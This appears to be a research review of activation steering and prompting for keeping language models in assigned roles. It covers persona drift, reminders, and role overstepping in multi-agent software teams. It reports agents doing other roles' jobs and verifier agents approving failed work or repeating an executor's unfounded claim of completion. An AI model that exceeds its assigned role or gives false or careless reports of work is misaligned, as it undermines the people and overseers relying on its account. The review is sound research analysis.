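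Adding a weak role vector to the prompt gave the best results. In five of the seven combinations of model and temperature, at least one vector strength kept answers coherent enough, and success rose by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone. No strength kept answers coherent enough for Qwen at temperature 1.5 or Llama at temperature 1. The reliable gains came from questions outside the role's field, which a model with only the prompt tends to answer like an ordinary assistant.

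The combination also lowered Qwen's average coherence at temperature 1 from 95.3 to 91.7 and raised the share of answers below the coherence threshold from 3.1% to 9.8%. Answers got longer too, which could make a role easier to notice. Among outside questions where the steered answer was no longer than the prompted one, Qwen's gain remained, but Llama's gain at temperature 0 shrank from 10.0 points to 1.8, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

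All these results depend on one judge, and mostly on how it separated 2s from 3s, because nearly every answer received one of those two scores for the role. To check the judge, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of Qwen answers without knowing which condition produced them. In each pair, the judge had scored one answer 3 and the other 2. The researcher agreed with the judge in 38 of the 49 pairs where they made a choice, or 77.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Random errors by the judge would not create a gap between conditions, but a bias toward certain vocabulary could, if steering produced more of it. The recognition test is not an independent check, because it used the same model as judge, with the same scoring criteria. Nobody checked the judge on Llama's answers or on conversations.

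### Why a distinct vector can fail to steer

Llama's vectors worked surprisingly badly, given that they passed nearly all of the same checks as Qwen's. The checks show that a role leaves a consistent trace in the activations. Steering also requires that changing this trace alters the words the model produces, and the later layers may not use the trace in that way.

An error in the steering code could also produce this pattern. To test for one, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a vector for answering in French by the same subtraction. At a strength of 0.2, it made Qwen write clean, coherent French in 76.7% of answers, so the code worked. It changed Llama's language too, but no strength produced a coherent French answer. Llama's problem therefore isn't limited to roles. The researchers changed the pass criterion after seeing some of Llama's output, but Llama failed under both versions.

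The failure in Llama may still be due to the particular method Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used. In an exploratory search, none of the 103 combinations of layer and strength they tried in Llama raised the average role score above the unsteered level, while 37 of 70 did in Qwen. They note that Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, successfully steered the same Llama model with a two-sided contrast, which compares a trait with its opposite instead of with the default. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not try this contrast or steer the prompt's tokens.

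The six role vectors in the experiment also had a part in common, which is their average. This shared part accounted for between 36% and 76% of a vector's squared length on Qwen, and between 65% and 84% on Llama. To see how this is calculated, suppose there are only two roles, with vectors (4, 3) for the lawyer and (4, −3) for the professor. Their average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3) for the lawyer and (0, −3) for the professor. The lawyer's squared length is 16 + 9 = 25, and the shared part contributes 16 of that, or 64%.

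The researchers injected the two parts separately into Qwen at temperature 1. The role-specific part raised success by 16.9 points and the shared part by only 4.4, although the shared part was on average about 14% larger when injected. Most of the steering effect thus came from what distinguishes one role from another. The role-specific effect ranged from 3.3 to 50.0 points across roles, so the average is of little use for predicting how well steering will work for a new occupation.

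It is unclear what the shared part represents. It could be a general shift that comes with playing any role. The researchers found that it was only weakly related to answer length. It may also include an artifact of the setup, because Qwen's default prompt contains a line identifying the model. The role prompt replaces that line, so subtracting the default could leave a trace of the missing line in all six vectors.

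The shared part may help explain Llama's weak response. The researchers scale each vector to a fixed size, so a larger shared part leaves a smaller role-specific part. From the figures above, the role-specific part is 49% to 80% as long as the whole vector on Qwen and 40% to 59% on Llama, though these ranges overlap. Injecting only the role-specific part into Llama would test this explanation, but the researchers ran that comparison only on Qwen. The explanation also doesn't account for the French vector's failure.

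### How much of a missing prompt a vector restores

A role vector may make a role's typical answers likely without being strong enough to make the model write them. *Cool as a Cucumber*, an undated online account of role-play experiments, measures this likelihood for roles ranging from lawyers and biologists to dragons, villages, socks and elm trees. After a model answers under a role prompt, the experimenter removes the prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of the same answer.

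Without the role prompt, the first tokens of an in-role response are very improbable. Later tokens become more probable because the preceding text indicates the role. The probabilities Gemma 3 27B assigned rose quickly but never quite reached their values with the prompt. Adding a role vector recovered most of the lost probability.

This test is easier than writing an answer because the model assigns each probability after reading the correct text up to that point. An early mistake therefore can't affect later predictions, and the text supplies more of the role as it goes on. When a model writes its own answer, an opening in the default assistant's voice may lead it to continue in that voice. The missing prompt also matters most at the opening, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't steer the first token of each answer.

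The results also suggest that occupations are hard to steer. The vectors for the lawyer, biologist and dragon had the weakest effects across six ways of computing them, and again in a word-guessing task, while those for the sock and elm tree had stronger effects. One likely reason is that a prompted lawyer's answers already resemble the default assistant's, which leaves the vector little to change, though this can't explain the dragon's result. *Cool as a Cucumber* suggests that the sock's vector may be cleaner because training text contains many lawyers with different inner lives but only a few talking socks, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

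### Holding a role for 30 turns

The best argument for steering may be that a vector does not weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Models such as Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers traced part of this drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a share of a fixed total, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation gets longer. Their remedy, split-softmax, guarantees the system prompt a minimum share.

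The researcher adds a steering vector at full strength to the activations at every new token, on turn 30 as on turn 1, so it doesn't compete for attention as a role prompt does. If role drift happened only because the prompt gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, a steered role should hold steady.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this with 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition, or three per role, using Qwen at temperature 1 and Llama at temperature 0. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for the role:

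| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Prompt and weak vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

The role faded in every condition. To compare the rates, the researchers fitted a slope to each conversation. On Qwen, the vector's scores fell more slowly than the prompt's by 0.0037 points per turn, but the 95% interval ran from 0.0013 faster to 0.0087 slower. Over the 25 turns between the middles of the first and last windows, a difference of 0.0087 per turn adds up to about 0.22 points, more than the 0.18 that the prompted model lost in total. The test therefore can't rule out either that steering prevents most of the decline or that it makes no difference.

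Combining the role prompt with the role vector worked less well over multiple turns than its results on single answers would suggest. On Qwen, the combination started highest but fell 0.0083 points per turn faster than the prompt alone, and ended at about the same level as the prompt. On Llama, it declined at about the same rate as the prompt alone. The vector alone declined slightly more slowly than the prompt on Llama, but it had less room to fall, since only 11.1% of its first answers succeeded, compared with 44.4% for the prompt.

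The vector may help late in a conversation. Over turns 26 to 30, the vector alone beat the prompt on Qwen by 13.3 points in success rate, and the combination beat the prompt on Llama by 11.1 points. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues call both results suggestive because they chose this window after seeing the first results. The p-values were 0.044 and 0.047, with no correction for the number of comparisons, so either lead could easily be due to chance. Answers that reached the length limit also counted as failures, and on Qwen in turns 21 to 30 these made up 35.0% of prompted answers but only 8.9% of steered ones. When the researchers excluded those answers, the vector still led on Qwen by 14.6 points.

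The researchers also tested whether steering fades because the model rereads its own earlier answers without the vector at each new turn, as it did in the main test. Keeping the steered activations from earlier turns made no measurable difference to the decline, so something else in the conversation must weaken the role. One possibility is the growing amount of ordinary text, which the model continues in the same manner whether or not something reminds it of its role.

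### Drift depends on the role and on the measure

A loss of 0.18 points out of 3 is small, and other roles fade much faster. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest part of the conversation on an 18-item clinical scale of ADHD symptoms (0 to 54). With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within 28 turns, 14 of them spoken by the student.

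The difference in size is large, though the scales aren't directly comparable. The lawyer role may be easier to sustain because it is close to the default assistant. The distractible student role requires a model to keep acting against its training to be orderly and helpful. The friend's messages also did not restate the role, so nothing in the conversation reminded the model of it.

Models also drift from their default manner, and Lu and colleagues found that the topic of conversation affects how much. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in 57 real coding sessions. They copied a session partway through, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the original session. They also asked the model the same question after meaningless filler text of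 equal length. A judge rated how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3, and the difference between the two ratings was the drift.

For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might reply after a long session that it prefers Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. The real session did not lower any model's rating on simple factual questions such as 7 times 8.

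The drift did not build up gradually. In the same session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 points after one step of work, Sonnet 4.6 reached the same level by step 25, and Opus 4.1 never clearly drifted. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, did not reset the drift. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the real history, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context rather than its length or the particular events. This is evidence against attention decay as the main explanation. However, all 23 models were reading a transcript written by Claude, so part of the effect may be imitation of another model's style.

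The size of the drift also depended heavily on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed Claude Sonnet 5 drifting by 0.165 points, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. Measures that need no judge, such as answer length, are more convincing. When Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for one command with no introduction, the median answer after a real session was 1.5 to 10 times as long as after filler, depending on the model and session. Drift still varies widely among newer models. In September 2026 tests, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

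### Reminders as an alternative

The simplest remedy for a fading role is to state it again, which requires no access to the model's activations. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. Slopes cover the period after the second rating, when the interventions could first take effect:

| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score (0–54) |
|---|---|---|
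| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full role prompt again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction written for the behaviour that had faded | 87% | 18.9 |

No intervention stopped the drift. Giving reminders only when the score had moved too far worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule. The effects were also brief, partly because the researchers removed each reminder from the model's context after a single reply. When the full prompt was given as a reminder on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the early decline before any reminders.

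The result for tailored instructions is probably too favourable. A separate model wrote them after seeing the student's starting and current scores on each of the 18 items. The same items determined the final result, so the instructions were aimed directly at the test. They may well have made the role more convincing in general, but only an independent measure could show this. Leins and colleagues treat this condition as exploratory.

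Ding and colleagues added a control that reminder studies need, a placebo. Their reminder was a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a brief, correctly formatted answer. The placebos had the same structure but concerned something irrelevant, such as unit conversions. They compared these on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5:

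| Text inserted | Mean rating (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| Reminder's instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

An irrelevant exchange thus produced about a quarter to nearly half of the reminder's improvement. Interrupting a session evidently helps, whatever the interruption contains. The rest of the improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the reminder nearly supplies the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally say so when asked what code it finds most beautiful.

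The reminder had little advantage over the placebo on tasks that it did not give away. Ding and colleagues asked for output in strict formats, such as CSV and YAML, and checked the results with a program. The model passed 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. A developer who sees better behaviour after restating a role therefore can't conclude that the role itself helped.

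Ding and colleagues also tried steering against drift in Qwen3-32B, using the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates default assistant behaviour from the average of many other roles. They measured how far a coding session had moved the model's activations along this axis and added back 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount. The activations returned towards their usual position, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and the ratings fell by 0.24 points. This is weak evidence that steering cannot reverse drift, because they tested only three strengths at one layer and did not check whether the text stayed fluent. The result does match the one on Llama, where an activation could represent the role without the answer expressing it.

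## Keeping agents to their own jobs in a software team

When several agents build a program together, a role limits what each agent should do as well as how it should write. Yang and colleagues used steering in two systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, to reduce role overstepping, such as a reviewer rewriting the code. They reported that the agents produced better software in less time. The drop in overstepping looks real, but how much of the improvement in the software comes from that drop is less clear.

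### How ChatDev and MetaGPT divide the work

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organises agents like a small software company. Work passes through design, coding and testing, and each phase is divided into subtasks in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. The two talk until they agree or reach ten rounds, and only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. All the agents run on the same language model, and their system prompts assign them roles such as chief executive (CEO) or tester.

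When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from those prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. But part of this effect may have little to do with dividing the work. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the model wrote command-line programs.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organizes agents into an assembly line with five roles. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager hands out the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality assurance (QA) engineer tests it. Instead of chatting, the agents post structured documents to a shared pool, and each agent picks out the ones it needs for its role.

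Both systems rely mainly on prompts to keep each agent to its own job. Qian and colleagues listed "role flipping" among the problems of letting agents talk freely, and responded by writing more detailed system prompts.

### Which agents overstep

Yang and colleagues define an agent as overstepping when it does something that another role's instruction assigns to that role. Suggestions don't count, so a reviewer may write that a function should check for empty input, but it oversteps if it writes the corrected function. They label an agent's whole transcript as overstepping if it contains at least one such act, and a task as overstepping if it has at least one such transcript.

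The researchers ran 2,000 preparatory tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and found that a few roles account for nearly all the overstepping:

| System | Role | Tasks in which the role overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | CEO | 35.7% |
| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 1.4% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 1.2% |
| ChatDev | Software test engineer | 0.7% |
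| MetaGPT | Product manager | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | QA engineer | 2.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 0.6% |

The agents that write the code almost never overstep, possibly because every conversation contains a request for a program. A model usually responds to such a request by writing the program, which is the programmer's job but a violation of the reviewer's role. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because the architect and the chief technology officer rarely overstep either.

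Agents running on larger models overstep their roles less, but still often. They overstepped in 55.9% of ChatDev tasks with a 2.5-billion-parameter model and 35.8% with a 14-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, tasks with overstepping had 20.75% lower quality scores and took 86.24% longer than tasks without it. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since a confusing request could cause both overstepping and bad code.

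### A vector, a probe and a variable strength

Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS) gives each role a steering vector and a probe that estimates how likely the agent is to be overstepping its role.

The vector v is the difference between the model's mean activations on the same subtask with and without the role instruction. Yang and colleagues do not rescale it to length 1, so a steering strength of 1 adds the average shift that the instruction produces. The role prompt also stays in place, so DRAS reinforces the prompt. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues got their best single-answer results from a similar combination of prompting and steering.

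The design has one possible flaw. In the paper's notation, the instruction comes after the subtask, and the researchers read the activation at the last token. Unless both inputs end with the same formatting tokens, one reading comes from the end of the instruction and the other from the end of the subtask. The vector would then include the difference between those two endings.

To train the probes, the researchers collected every overstepping transcript that a role produced in the 2,000 preparatory tasks, along with an equal number of adherent ones. They used 80% of these to build the vectors and probes and 20% for validation. The probe reads the activation h at the end of a transcript and calculates

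p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned numbers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability. This recipe needs plenty of failures to learn from. The code reviewer overstepped in about 370 of the 2,000 tasks, but the programmer did so in only about 28.

While the agent writes, the probe recalculates p at every token, and DRAS changes the activation to

h′ = h + αpv

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first tracks the reviewer role, and the second rises as the model gets closer to writing code. Let v = (5, 0), w = (0, 1.1), b = −4.4 and α = 0.8, the strength the researchers used for Llama.

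| Activation h | Probe score w·h + b | p | αp | Steered activation h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | (1.4, 2) |
| (1, 6) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | (4.6, 6) |

The second push is nine times as large as the first. The vector changes a different number from the one the probe measures, so steering strengthens the role without directly removing the sign of trouble that the probe detects. The probe measures the activation at the layer where DRAS steers, before the push is applied, so earlier pushes can affect the measurement only through the words the model has since written. If those words stay within the role, p should fall and the steering should weaken by itself.

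Steering along the probe's own direction w may not change whether an agent oversteps, because the probe can rely on anything that goes along with overstepping, such as the presence of a code block. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested directions for predicting correct answers. Adding them changed the model's output but did not consistently raise its success on new questions.

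*RAPTOR* (2026) also uses a probe to set the steering strength, but it looks for the smallest push that moves the probe's probability to 0.9999. DRAS makes the push proportional to the estimated risk, without checking that it is large enough. RAPTOR checks this, but only against the probe's own output, so passing the check doesn't prove that the behaviour has changed.

### Results on 1,200 software tasks

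Yang and colleagues tested DRAS with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,200 software requests that Qian and colleagues had assembled for ChatDev, which cover games, education, work and other uses. They derived the vectors, probes and settings from SWE-Dev, a separate dataset of features to add to existing code. They steered only the roles that often overstep, namely the CEO, chief product officer and code reviewer in ChatDev and the two managers in MetaGPT.

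They compared DRAS with three other remedies. The few-shot prompt adds a reminder and two examples, one of staying in the role and one of overstepping. In the second remedy, GPT-4o judges each response, and if it finds overstepping, the agent has to answer again with an explanation of what went wrong. The third is fine-tuning on 800 adherent transcripts per role. The results for ChatDev with Qwen were:

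| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Overstepping transcripts | Quality (0–1) | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 42.67% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 s | 37,700 |
| Few-shot prompt | 25.92% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 s | 31,900 |
| Judge and regenerate | 15.25% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 s | 26,100 |
| DRAS | 7.75% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 s | 24,300 |

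On MetaGPT with Llama, DRAS reduced the share of tasks with overstepping from 25.33% to 7.83%, and the number of overstepping transcripts from 423 to 114. Across all four combinations of system and model, DRAS raised quality by 10.0% to 11.1%, made the work 1.50 to 1.61 times as fast, and used 26.8% to 38.7% fewer tokens.

The quality score is the average of three measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, executability is the share that compile and run, and consistency is the similarity between embeddings of the request and the code. For ChatDev with Qwen, DRAS raised the number of complete programs by 47 out of 1,200 and the number that ran by 101. About half the gain in quality came from consistency, which rose from 0.693 to 0.819. It accounted for about 60% of the gain in two of the other three combinations. None of the measures tests whether a program does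 what the user asked. Qian and colleagues chose them because writing functional tests for so many kinds of software was impractical.

The gains are also larger than a reduction in overstepping alone would explain. If 42.67% of tasks involve overstepping and take 86.24% longer than the rest, an overall average of 341 seconds means the rest take about 250 seconds on average. Removing all overstepping should bring the overall average down to about 250 seconds, but DRAS brought it to 211 with some overstepping left. The same calculation for quality gives a ceiling of about 0.829, and DRAS scored 0.838. Both calculations assume that the figures for overstepping tasks and the overall averages cover the same set of requests, which the paper does not specify. If they do, the steering probably helps in some other way too, perhaps by making the agents write less.

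A developer without access to a model's activations can still get part of the benefit. The few-shot prompt achieved 37% to 69% of DRAS's quality gain, depending on the system and model. Judging and regenerating made every combination of system and model slower than doing nothing. It also left 257 overstepping transcripts, even though the researchers used the same judge to catch and count the overstepping. Qwen apparently often overstepped again after reading what it had done wrong.

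Fine-tuning came close to DRAS on ChatDev with Qwen but did worse on MetaGPT with Llama, where agents still overstepped in 19.33% of tasks. It also needed 45.3 GB of memory to prepare, compared with 16.4 GB for DRAS, and 8.7 times as much computation per role.

The success with Llama is somewhat surprising, because occupational vectors hardly affected the same model in Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' experiment. Several differences in method could matter. DRAS steers at layer 22 instead of 12, derives the vector from the input instead of the answers, and keeps the role prompt. The task is also easier here, since Llama only has to stop doing something that its prompt already rules out.

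### Constant against adaptive steering

Yang and colleagues also tested what the probe contributes. Constant steering adds the vector at a fixed strength at every token. On/off steering uses the same probe but adds the vector only when p is above 0.5.

| System and model | Steering | Tasks with overstepping | Overstepping transcripts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen | Constant | 5.92% | 93 | 0.821 |
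| ChatDev, Qwen | On/off | 9.83% | 151 | 0.822 |
| ChatDev, Qwen | DRAS | 7.75% | 132 | 0.838 |
| MetaGPT, Llama | Constant | 6.75% | 92 | 0.742 |
| MetaGPT, Llama | On/off | 10.50% | 147 | 0.751 |
| MetaGPT, Llama | DRAS | 7.83% | 114 | 0.761 |

Constant steering reduced overstepping the most because it also acts in cases the probe misses. But it also steered agents that were already doing their own jobs, and these sometimes produced meaningless text. Some of its advantage may come from that text, because the researchers told the judge to ignore the quality and correctness of the output. A reviewer that writes nonsense therefore passes as long as it doesn't write the programmer's code.

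Most of the benefit still comes from the vector. Constant steering achieved 79% of DRAS's quality gain on ChatDev with Qwen and 75% on MetaGPT with Llama. The probe added the rest, though the comparison may overstate its contribution. The researchers chose α by testing a range of values but do not describe a separate search for the best constant strength. If constant steering used the same α, it steered every token at DRAS's maximum strength. Half that strength might have caused less damage while still preventing most of the overstepping.

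The on/off results show why a gradual response helps. When the probe outputs 0.4 for several tokens, the on/off rule applies no steering, while DRAS already applies 40% of its full push. However, the researchers tried only one threshold, and a lower one would have started steering sooner. Activation capping is also conditional, but it needs no separate probe.

Limiting how long the steering lasts might also protect quality. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of full steering and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It was also competitive with methods that adapt the steering strength. A reviewer agent usually oversteps late in its answer, so the effect of early steering would have to last until then. Zhu and Zhu found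 that the effect can last through a long stretch of reasoning, at least when the steering targets the format of the final answer.

### A code reviewer's transcript

One ChatDev transcript shows the probe in use. The program was supposed to present facts about different cultures but only printed a greeting. The code reviewer's instruction was to give its most important comment and suggest revisions.

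Yang and colleagues first ran the probe without steering. The reviewer correctly commented that the main feature was missing and suggested importing some modules, writing a function to fetch the facts and letting the user interact with the program. It then announced an updated version and began writing it in Python. The probe's estimate started to rise before the reviewer wrote any code. With steering, the reviewer made the same complaint but wrote no code. Instead, it told the programmer to add a source of facts, write the selection and display functions and update the main function.

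An early rise is useful because once the reviewer has announced an updated version of the code, the most natural continuation is code, and steering toward reviewing has to work against that. Waiting to judge the finished answer also wastes all the tokens spent on it.

The early warning is also somewhat surprising, since the researchers trained the probe only on the ends of complete transcripts. Those transcripts probably often end in code when the reviewer oversteps and in prose when it doesn't, so the probe could have learned only to recognise code. In this case its estimate rose before any code appeared, perhaps because the list of suggestions had started to read like a plan for writing the program. A single chosen example doesn't show how often the probe gives such a warning, or how often its estimate rises when the reviewer doesn't go on to overstep. The quality lost under constant steering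 suggests that steering in response to false alarms would also lower quality.

### What the judge and the clarity score measure

The overstepping counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, Yang and colleagues labelled 100 ChatDev transcripts by hand without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o had classified half of them as overstepping. The hand labels matched its verdicts in 100% of cases for the CEO, 98% for the chief product officer and 96% for the code reviewer. This is good agreement. Overstepping is easier to judge than whether an answer sounds like a lawyer's, because the judge can look for a definite act.

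Even a small error rate matters once overstepping is rare. If each of the three steered roles in ChatDev produced one transcript per task, a judge that wrongly cleared 2% of the 3,600 transcripts would miss about 70 oversteps, more than half as many as the 132 it counted. Such errors could not explain the fall from 987 to 132, but they make the small differences between steering methods less certain. The manual check also covered only ChatDev with Qwen.

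The role clarity score, the other measure of role adherence, is weaker evidence. It is the cosine similarity between an agent's transcript and its role instruction, using embeddings from the model that plays the agent. DRAS raised it from 0.621 to 0.832 on ChatDev with Qwen. But the steering vector comes from the effect of that same instruction, so steering could raise the score by making the agent repeat the instruction's vocabulary, even if a reviewer agent, for example, still wrote code itself.

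The measure is a simplified form of one that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, introduced. Their version compares each agent's behaviour with every role description, then converts the similarities for each agent into shares that add up to 1. If S is the table of these shares and I is the table for perfect separation, with 1 for each agent's own role and 0 elsewhere, then

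clarity = 1 / (1 + ‖S − I‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two roles that the embeddings cannot tell apart, every share is 0.5, every entry of S − I is 0.5 or −0.5, the norm is 1 and the clarity is 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models playing ChatDev's CEO and chief product officer on transcripts in which both kept to their roles. In one version, they also trained the models to raise the clarity score.

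| Model | Fine-tuning | Tasks with overstepping | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 46.4% | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Transcripts only | 10.6% | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Transcripts and clarity | 8.4% | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transcripts only | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transcripts and clarity | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Fine-tuning on transcripts alone removed most or all of the overstepping but barely changed the clarity score. The score rose substantially only when the researchers trained the models to raise it, and that training made little further difference to overstepping. The score also started close to 0.5, so if it covers only these two roles, they were barely distinguishable in the embeddings at first. A higher clarity score is therefore poor evidence that an agent has kept to its job.

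Fine-tuning also looks stronger in these results than in the DRAS comparison. Yang and colleagues describe a simpler version of fine-tuning, which adapts two of the model's attention matrices instead of four and has no clarity term.

Estimates of how often agents overstep their roles vary widely. For ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of requests, Zhou and colleagues report overstepping in 81.33% of tasks, and Yang and colleagues in 42.67%. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues rely on a marker that an agent should write when it has reached a decision. On SWE-Dev, Qwen's rate was 46.4% or 67.0%, depending on which form of the marker they counted.

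The link between overstepping and quality is also inconsistent. Fine-tuning by Zhou and colleagues cut overstepping on those requests from 81.33% to 15.54%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and slightly fewer programs ran. DRAS reduced overstepping by fewer percentage points but raised quality six times as much.

### Enforcing roles with permissions

A developer can also make overstepping impossible instead of discouraging it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the operating system separates three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything. An executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's work, then passes or fails it.

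The researchers compared enforced roles with roles assigned only in prompts, on 25 tasks and with models from three families. They used a fixed set of rules to flag turns in which an agent broke its role.

| | Prompts only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Turns that broke a role | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Verifier's attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Cases of the executor planning | 261 | 416 |

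Permissions cut the verifier's attempts to edit code by 72%, but the overall rate of violations hardly changed, because the executor did more planning. It could no longer read the requirements, so it may have been filling in what the planner had failed to pass on. The executor's tool use contained only about a fifth of the key details from the planner's messages.

The pass rates were about the same whether or not the verifier could take over, which is evidence against the idea that overstepping causes bad software. They come from programs that check the finished work, so they are more reliable than measures of similarity between texts. The models may have been good enough that a verifier's edits did little harm. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because with about 150 runs per condition, each pass rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points.

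It is also unclear how much the separate roles help. With Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, Kim and colleagues found that removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, and that the full team did no better overall than a single agent. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark's released runs for six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier instead lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. But in that analysis too, the full team did not significantly outperform a fully informed single agent once runs that lacked only the final sign-off were counted as passes.

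Verifiers often did their own job badly. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic checks, they approved it 49.4% of the time. Some never looked at the executor's evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes similar neglect in agents that turn other agents' reports into a final answer. Across eight models, these agents left out stated limitations from up to 65% of the claims they cited.

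The overstepping judge would pass a reviewer that approved bad code without reading it, because that reviewer would not be doing another agent's job. To find out whether steering improves code review, researchers would need to plant bugs in the code and count how many the reviewer finds with and without steering. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test.

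## Holding a chatbot in its default assistant role

Even without a role prompt, a chatbot has a role, because its developer has trained it to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. It can slip out of this role much as it can slip out of an assigned one, such as lawyer or code reviewer. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that this default role lies roughly along one direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also reported that keeping activations from falling too low along that direction prevented many harmful answers.

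### Mapping 275 roles

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, with five role prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Asking every question under each of a role's five prompts produced 1,200 answers per role. Another 1,200 answers came from the default assistant, under prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or with no system prompt.

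GPT-4.1 mini then judged how fully the model had taken on each role. In a full performance, the model never mentioned being an AI, while in a partial one it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's character. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial performances, so one role could produce two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

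To find the main differences among these vectors, they used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from every vector and finds the direction along which the results vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose there were four role vectors of two numbers each:

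| Role | Vector | After subtracting the average, (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | (6, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Consultant | (6, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Ghost | (0, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Bard | (0, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The squares of the first numbers add up to 36 and those of the second numbers to 4. The first component is therefore (1, 0), and it accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variation. Researchers have to work out what a PCA component means themselves by looking at the roles on each end.

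In the real models, the first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles lined up in nearly the same way in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant was only 0.03 from the end with the reviewer, on a scale where the roles' positions run from 0 to 1. On the next nine components it was much nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end.

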